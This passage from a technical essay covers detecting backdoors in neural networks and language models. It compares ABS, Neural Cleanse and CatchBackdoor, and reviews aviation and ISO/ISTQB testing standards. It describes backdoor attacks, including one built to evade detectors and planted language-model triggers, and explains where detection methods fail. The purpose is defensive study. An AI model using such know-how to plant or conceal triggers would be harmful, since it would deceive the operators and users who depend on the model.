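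Plots of the neural network's average output against one input value at a time did reveal the backdoor. The predicted chance of an attack dropped sharply, for no obvious reason, when the time-to-live values varied slightly. But another plot showed an equally strange dependence on the average time-to-live, which came from how the datasets were made. Making the plots didn't require examining any neurons, but a person still had to work out what caused the odd behaviour.

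Hardware engineers had already tried treating unused parts of a design as suspicious. In *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) proposed unused circuit identification, which flags circuitry that never affects an output during a chip's verification tests. It caught all three backdoors they planted in a processor, but it also flagged some legitimate circuits, so their system used slower software in place of every flagged circuit. Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011) showed in *Defeating UCI* that malicious circuits can escape the method, so a design with no flagged circuits may still contain one. They also point out that adding tests makes the method less likely to flag a hidden attack, because fewer parts of the design stay idle. Similarly, a clean test suite that activates more of a neural network's neurons leaves fewer to treat as suspicious.

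### Stimulating one neuron at a time

A tester can also use a network's internal activity to look for the trigger itself. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) does this by setting a neuron's activation directly, even if no available input would produce that value. The name is short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the medical technique of applying an electric current to parts of the brain.

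The method works in three stages:

1. The tester runs a clean input through the network, replaces one neuron's activation with a series of different values, and records how the scores for the labels change.
2. If high values of one neuron strongly raise the score of the same label whatever the input shows, the neuron becomes a suspect.
3. An optimisation procedure looks for a change to the input that activates the suspect neuron and makes inputs from other classes get that label. If such a change works consistently, the method reports a backdoor.

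For example, suppose a neuron stays between 0 and 2 on clean pictures. The tester sets it to 10 while running the network on pictures of a cat, a ship and a frog, and the network classifies all three as "airplane". The neuron might belong to a backdoor, but it might also be a normal detector for wings, which would raise the score for "airplane" too. The third stage is needed to distinguish these two cases.

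Stimulation sets a neuron's activation directly, so a tester can see the effect of a high value without having the trigger. Coverage testing only shows what a network does with the activations that the test inputs produce, and clean inputs may never drive a backdoor neuron to a high value. Stimulation also doesn't require the neuron to be completely idle on clean inputs.

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested it on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, covering seven architectures and six datasets. Given only one clean input per label, it detected over 90% of the backdoored models in most settings and all of them in many. The triggers included patches of various sizes and photo filters, which change the pixels of each picture differently. They also scanned 30 models downloaded from the internet and found suspicious behaviour in at least one.

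Neural Cleanse, the method used for comparison, doesn't look at inner neurons. It searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign inputs to each label, and reports a backdoor if one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others. On CIFAR-10, with triggers covering 6% of the image, it caught about 67% of backdoored models when it had all 50,000 training images, but only 20% with one image per label. It can also find a natural feature instead of the trigger. In one example, the trigger was a yellow rectangle that made a network classify images as airplanes, but in 40% of attempts the search produced a pattern resembling a wing.

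ABS depends on several assumptions, which its designers state openly:

- The trigger works on almost any input, whatever its original label.
- Each target label has only one trigger.
- Stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's score.

The last of these matters most if backdoors can be spread over many neurons, as in the intrusion-detection network. The tester could stimulate groups of neurons instead, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

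A detection is still much more informative than a coverage score. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored networks and 5% of clean ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 18, which would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 15%. The tester also has a candidate trigger to try on new images. If adding it makes the network classify cats, ships and frogs all as airplanes, the labels on those images show that the network is wrong. If the method finds nothing, the tester learns less, because the network may have a backdoor that violates one of the method's assumptions.

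### Following the most influential neurons

CatchBackdoor, the method that Jin and colleagues developed, doesn't assume that one neuron is enough. It links the neurons with the greatest influence in successive layers into a path, by default three per layer, and looks for a trigger that activates this path. The influence of a neuron is the gradient of the network's loss, a measure of its error, with respect to the neuron's activation:

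influence of neuron n on input x = ∂(loss on x) / ∂(activation of n on x)

A neuron's influence can differ greatly from its activity. Suppose the score for a label is 0.01a + 5b, and neuron a has an activation of 10 while neuron b has one of 0.2. Neuron a is fifty times as active, but increasing it by 1 adds only 0.01 to the score, while increasing b by 1 adds 5. Pruning neurons with the lowest average activation would remove b first, whereas CatchBackdoor would follow b.

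Clean networks also have influential paths, so an influential path is not by itself evidence of a backdoor. In two classifiers, Jin and colleagues replaced the values for the class actually shown with those along the most influential path for another class, which changed between 84% and 97% of the answers to that other class. The method looks for a path reached by searches from many different starting images and derives its candidate triggers from that path.

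The team compared CatchBackdoor with eight other methods on seven image networks and up to eleven kinds of attack. For four of these attacks, the table gives the label change rate, the share of inputs with candidate triggers that get the same label. A rate above 50% counts as a detection. The team tested DFST, which uses a change of visual style as the trigger, only on the four colour-image networks.

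| Attack | ABS | CatchBackdoor |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 86–92% | 90–94% |
| Hidden trigger | missed on four networks, 52–59% on three | 71–77% |
| Adversarial backdoor embedding | missed on all seven networks | 75–91% |
| DFST | missed on two networks, 52–57% on two | 55–61% |

Adversarial backdoor embedding is designed to evade detectors, and ABS missed it. When Jin and colleagues restricted their method to one neuron per layer, it could not produce a high label change rate for this attack either. With three neurons per layer, the rate rose above 65% on the largest network. They conclude that several neurons produce this backdoor together, which would explain ABS's failure.

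CatchBackdoor detected every attack in the comparison, though some of the rates for DFST were only just above the limit. It also worked on large triggers, although the label change rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 94% for a 3 × 3 pixel patch to 70% for a 22 × 22 patch, which covers almost half the image. Neural Cleanse missed all the patches of 10 × 10 pixels or more. CatchBackdoor's rate still averaged about 73% when it started from random noise instead of clean images.

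The method does less well on deeper networks, and the team suspects that redundant neurons obscure the path. On some clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels, a rival method achieved slightly higher rates. Like ABS, the method looks for a single target label, so it might miss a backdoor that sends different inputs to different labels, such as the one that turned each digit into the next.

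Even part of a trigger can have an effect inside the network. On a small set of ImageNet photographs with a BadNets trigger, inputs containing only parts of the trigger began to activate the same influential neurons as the complete one. A search that follows those neurons can make progress before it has the whole trigger, while a tester who watches only the network's outputs may see no change until the trigger is complete.

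### Recovering triggers in language models

These searches use gradients to adjust each pixel a little at a time. This doesn't work directly for text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Trying every phrase is also impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, which would take more than 30,000 years to test at a thousand per second.

*Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* extends the approach behind ABS to text. The method converts the model into an equivalent form that gradients can pass through, then searches for a probability distribution over words, in which each probability indicates how likely the word is to belong to the trigger.

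One way to picture such a search is to replace a word in the input with a weighted mixture. A language model represents each word w by a list of numbers v(w). If p(w) is the weight of that word, the mixture is

v = Σ p(w) × v(w), where the weights add up to 1

A small change in the weights on the words causes a small change in the model's output, so the search can follow a gradient. If it ends with a weight of 0.7 on one word and small weights on all the others, the tester has a candidate to try in ordinary text. However, an effect found with this weighted mixture of words may disappear when a single real word replaces it.

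Triggers are also harder to recover from models that write whole answers. ABS and CatchBackdoor both look for an input change that repeatedly produces the same label. Such a model has no fixed list of labels, so the tester has to decide which behaviour to search for. A search for the gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted in some models might miss their trigger for German output.

The model's output may also provide little guidance for a search, since some of these backdoors don't respond to phrases that are merely close to the trigger. Internal activity could provide earlier clues, as it did for partial triggers in photographs, but that was observed in image classifiers and hasn't been established for text. Kaneko's method for reconstructing trigger rules can't help at this stage because it needs triggered examples.

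## What aviation and software-testing standards ask for

Developers often measure coverage to satisfy someone else, such as an aviation authority or a customer, and the score helps only if it counts under the standards that party follows. Software-testing documents describe neuron coverage (NC) and related criteria mainly as ways to find gaps in a test suite. In aviation, the main standard for machine learning seems to be unfinished, so there is no settled rule for replacing the structural coverage that DO-178C requires with a neural coverage score.

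### Where the aviation documents stand

DO-178C expects engineers to trace code to requirements. This is difficult with machine learning because it infers functions from data instead of hard-coding them from requirements (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*).

SAE International, another standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. SAE International published the committee's statement of concerns as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports the conclusion that existing standards are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry needs new ways to show compliance.

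The committee has since been writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, while EUROCAE's list of documents gave a target of 31 December 2026. It still appears to be a draft.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, studied design assurance for neural networks in two projects with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up. They published research reports in 2020 and 2021, but a manufacturer can't claim compliance with these as it can with DO-178C. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, is closer to a set of rules. It gives guidance for systems that assist people and for systems that make decisions under human oversight (EASA, 2024).

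In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems. It opened a three-month consultation on the proposal, which Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes as the first step in a longer rulemaking task.

The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and plans. The agency says aviation still lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*.

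### What takes the place of the coverage objective

A neural network on an aircraft consists of trained weights and a program that does the arithmetic. The program is ordinary software, and the existing rules suit it well. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that one of the FAA's guiding principles is to use existing civil aviation processes. For hardware, EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) includes an appendix on whether graphics processors that run neural networks could comply with existing guidance.

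Structural coverage of the program is easy to achieve. It is still worth measuring because it could expose a backdoor written into the code, as it did in the door program, but it can't expose one in the weights.

For the weights, EASA and Daedalean developed an approach called learning assurance. Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and the matching tests on the way up. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, making a W. The developer specifies and collects the data, trains the model, and checks both the training and the result. The developer then converts the model into the form that will run on the aircraft and verifies it again. The two projects together covered every step of this process, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021).

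Several of these checks serve a purpose that structural coverage serves for ordinary software. In one, the developer shows that the data covers the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a runway detector, the developer might list distance, altitude, visibility, time of day and wind. Dividing each into four ranges gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and the developer can count how many have enough images.

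This kind of coverage has an advantage over NC because its gaps show the developer what data to collect, such as images from low altitude in fog at dusk. A developer can't tell from an idle neuron what data is missing. But full data coverage doesn't rule out a trigger either. A yellow sticker beside the runway isn't among the five conditions, so a dataset can fill all 1,024 combinations without showing one. A developer could add "sticker present" as a sixth condition, but would have to suspect stickers first.

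To check that training is stable, the developer also repeats it with different starting weights or slightly different data and compares the results. If the poisoned images remain in the data, the network will probably learn the same backdoor each time, so the results will be similar.

Developers also test whether the trained model is stable under small changes to its input and robust under adverse conditions. Of these checks, a robustness test that covers parts of the image with random objects is probably the most likely to expose a visible trigger. It might have exposed the stickers that Gu and colleagues used as triggers on traffic signs, if one of the random objects had looked enough like them.

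These checks give good evidence about how a model behaves in the conditions its developer had in mind. But none of them gives engineers a way to find an unwanted function before anyone knows its trigger, as they can in ordinary software by examining code that the tests never ran.

### Could weights count as parameter data?

DO-178C already has rules for parameter data items, which are sets of values in a separate file that influence the software's behaviour without changing its executable code. An airline might use one file for each version of an aircraft, for example. The list of master keys in the door program would also be a parameter data item.

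Weights fit this description, since replacing them changes the network's answers without changing the program. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) defines a parameter as an internal variable that affects how a model computes its outputs, and gives the weights of a neural network as an example. That is the usual meaning in machine learning, but calling weights parameters in this sense doesn't by itself make DO-178C's rules apply to them.

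Under those rules, engineers can verify a parameter file separately from the program if they meet four conditions:

- Tests show that the program correctly handles every file with the permitted structure and values.
- The program copes safely with files that break those limits.
- Engineers can verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.
- They can manage the file as a separate item, with its own records.

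If they can't meet these conditions, they have to verify the program and the file together. The third condition is hard to meet for a neural network, because nearly everything the network does results from the file's contents. A change in the weights would therefore require new tests of the whole network.

DO-178C also sets objectives for the file itself. Each value must be correct, consistent with the others and in line with the requirements, and the file must contain nothing that the requirements don't define. Engineers must verify every element. An engineer who compared the file with the list of permitted keys would find the extra identity number that MC/DC missed among the master keys.

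It is hard to say what "correct" means for a weight. Sun and colleagues tested a network with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which would have 56,180 weights and biases if each layer connects fully to the next. No requirement explains why one of them should be 0.0371 rather than 0.0412.

A developer could make the trained weights themselves the requirement and check that the file on the aircraft matches them. This simple check would catch someone who altered the weights after training. But a backdoor that came from poisoned training data would already be in the reference weights, so the file would pass.

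The alternative is to write requirements for the network's behaviour, such as recognising a runway from a given distance. An engineer then can't check the weights individually and must test the whole network. Treating weights as parameter data would give a developer good control over which file is on the aircraft, but it wouldn't show that the file is free of planted behaviour.

### Criteria in the ISO/IEC documents

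Software-testing standards are further along and address neural coverage directly. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), a technical report on testing AI-based systems, has separate clauses on neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage, and another on how effective these measures are. The report is informative and sets no requirements, so a tester can't comply with it by reaching a certain coverage score.

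The report describes the difficulty of finding an oracle as the main challenge. This problem is broader and matters more for backdoors, and none of the coverage criteria solves it. The report was still in force when its latest review closed in March 2026.

The newer ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025 as part of a series on testing AI, covers similar topics with more authority. It contains requirements as well as guidance. Testers first identify what could go wrong with a system, then choose tests that address those risks. One clause covers common measures of test coverage, and another covers specialist ones.

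Under a risk-based standard, testers choose each measure to address a particular risk. A tester who lists "hidden trigger" as a risk and chooses NC as the response would have to explain why NC would reveal one. The experiments on the poisoned digit classifier make that hard, since clean images alone brought its NC to 100%. Other parts of the series are more directly helpful. Part 7 gives guidance on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and Part 8 covers generative systems that answer text prompts.

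### Neuron coverage in the ISTQB syllabus

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) certifies software testers, so its syllabus affects what many of them learn about neuron coverage. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (2021) notes that ordinary code coverage has little value for a neural network because mostly the same code runs each time. It describes five coverage criteria for neurons, which share their names with five of the six in TR 29119-11. Candidates must be able to describe these criteria, but the syllabus doesn't set a coverage level to reach.

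ISTQB notes that papers on the subject had only appeared since 2017 and that there was little objective evidence that the measures work. It adds that there is also little such evidence for statement and decision coverage, although regulators have required them for software in aircraft and medical devices.

This comparison is fair for correlations with faults, since code coverage correlates only modestly with faults in ordinary programs too. But code coverage also helps engineers find code that no requirement calls for, and this use doesn't depend on the correlation. The modest correlation is therefore no reason to accept weak evidence for neural coverage.

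The 2021 syllabus also notes that NC saturates quickly at a threshold of zero, so ISTQB suggests that NC may be most useful for flagging inadequate tests. A low score gives the tester a reason to look for missing kinds of input, although the idle neurons may be harmless. A full score doesn't show that the tests are adequate.

This edition of the ISTQB syllabus misdefines sign-sign coverage (SS), which is supposed to show that one neuron affects another in the next layer. Sun and colleagues therefore require all other neurons in the earlier layer to keep their signs, but ISTQB requires this of the other neurons in the later layer. Under ISTQB's definition, every neuron in the earlier layer could change sign between two tests and the pair would still count, although nobody could tell which of those neurons had caused the change in the later layer. The syllabus mentions that SS resembles MC/DC,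 but the resemblance depends on keeping the signs of the other neurons in the earlier layer fixed.

The April 2026 second edition of the *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shortens the treatment and changes the list of criteria.

| Criterion | TR 29119-11 (2020) | First edition (2021) | Second edition (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | yes | yes, with a threshold of 0 | yes, with a threshold the tester sets |
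| Threshold coverage | yes | yes | part of NC |
| Sign-change and value-change coverage | yes | yes | no |
| SS | yes | yes | no |
| Layer coverage | yes | mentioned briefly | no |
| KMNC and NBC | no clause of their own | no | yes |

The new definitions also differ from those in the research papers. For neuron boundary coverage (NBC), Dussa-Zieger and colleagues count the share of neurons that go above or below their training range. In the network with four neurons, this gives 25%, compared with 12.5% under the usual formula. Two testers could follow published definitions and still report different scores for the same tests.

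For k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), the syllabus divides each neuron's "possible output range" into sections, while the original criterion divides the range seen in training. The difference matters for ReLU neurons, whose output has no fixed upper limit.

Dussa-Zieger and colleagues no longer comment on the shortage of evidence, even though most studies published in the meantime found that coverage correlates poorly with faults. They do warn that structural coverage alone doesn't guarantee that a network will generalise well or cope with real-world variation, because a network can learn a spurious correlation and produce the right activations for the wrong reasons. They therefore recommend using other techniques as well, and add that few commercial tools support these coverage measures.

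A backdoor is close to a spurious correlation that someone planted on purpose, so the warning would apply to it, although the section on coverage doesn't mention backdoors or poisoned data.

### The case for keeping coverage

Both editions still give a reason to measure coverage. The 2021 syllabus says that monitoring and improving coverage helps testers design new tests. The 2026 edition makes the same case for neural networks specifically. If some neurons never activate, the tests may have left part of the model's behaviour unexplored, and testers can look for inputs that reach it.

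This use is reasonable, and it relies on coverage much less than the high-coverage inference does, because the tester treats a gap as a suggestion for another test and concludes nothing from the absence of gaps. The experiments on language models provide some support for it, since less varied test suites reliably scored lower on NBC and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC). It works less well with criteria that a few inputs can saturate.

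Repeatability is a further advantage, though neither edition mentions it in its section on neural coverage. Two people who run the same tests on the same weights with the same settings should get the same score, whereas an expert's opinion that a test suite looks thorough is harder to reproduce. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues describe locked systems, whose behaviour stays fixed after release, as largely deterministic, apart from small variations in hardware and rounding. A score can therefore help to document which tests someone ran and to check later changes to the suite, although being repeatable does not make it informative.

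These uses are much weaker than DO-178C's use of code coverage. The ISTQB syllabi list neural criteria, explain them and suggest when they might help, but don't require a score or describe how to resolve a gap. A developer who cites either edition as proof that the industry accepts NC as evidence of safety would be exaggerating.

### What testers should do about poisoned data

The 2026 syllabus also has a table that pairs risks in the training data with tests that could reduce them. For poisoned training data, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues list four approaches, and neural coverage isn't one of them. A similar table for risks in the trained model doesn't include it either.

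- Data provenance testing checks where the data came from. It addresses the cause of the problem and needs no knowledge of the trigger.
- Exploratory data analysis uses charts, clustering and similar methods to find anomalies. It might reveal 600 digits with the same white square and the same label, but 250 documents in a vast collection of text would be much harder to spot.
- A/B testing compares two versions of a system on the same inputs.
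- Red teaming has people attack the system, so they might try out possible triggers.

A/B testing is the weakest of these if the comparison uses only clean inputs. In the first BadNets experiment, the backdoored network did slightly better on clean images than the normal one, so a tester choosing between them on that basis would have picked the backdoored network.

Statistical testing has the same limitation. According to the syllabus, 299 tests without a failure support a claim of 99% reliability with 95% confidence, because a system that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). The claim applies to inputs like those in the tests. If one ordinary image in a million contained the trigger, 299 tests would have about a 0.03% chance of including such an image, but an attacker can supply one at any time.

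Metamorphic testing, which Dussa-Zieger and colleagues recommend when correct answers are hard to obtain, could do more against a visible trigger. The tester states how a change to the input should affect the output, then checks whether it does. For a digit classifier, one rule is that a small mark in the corner shouldn't change the answer. A tester who checked this rule on the poisoned network, using a white square as the mark, would see the answer change to 7 for digit after digit, even without labels. The rule serves as an oracle, which coverage lacks, but the tester still has to think of the right kind of mark.
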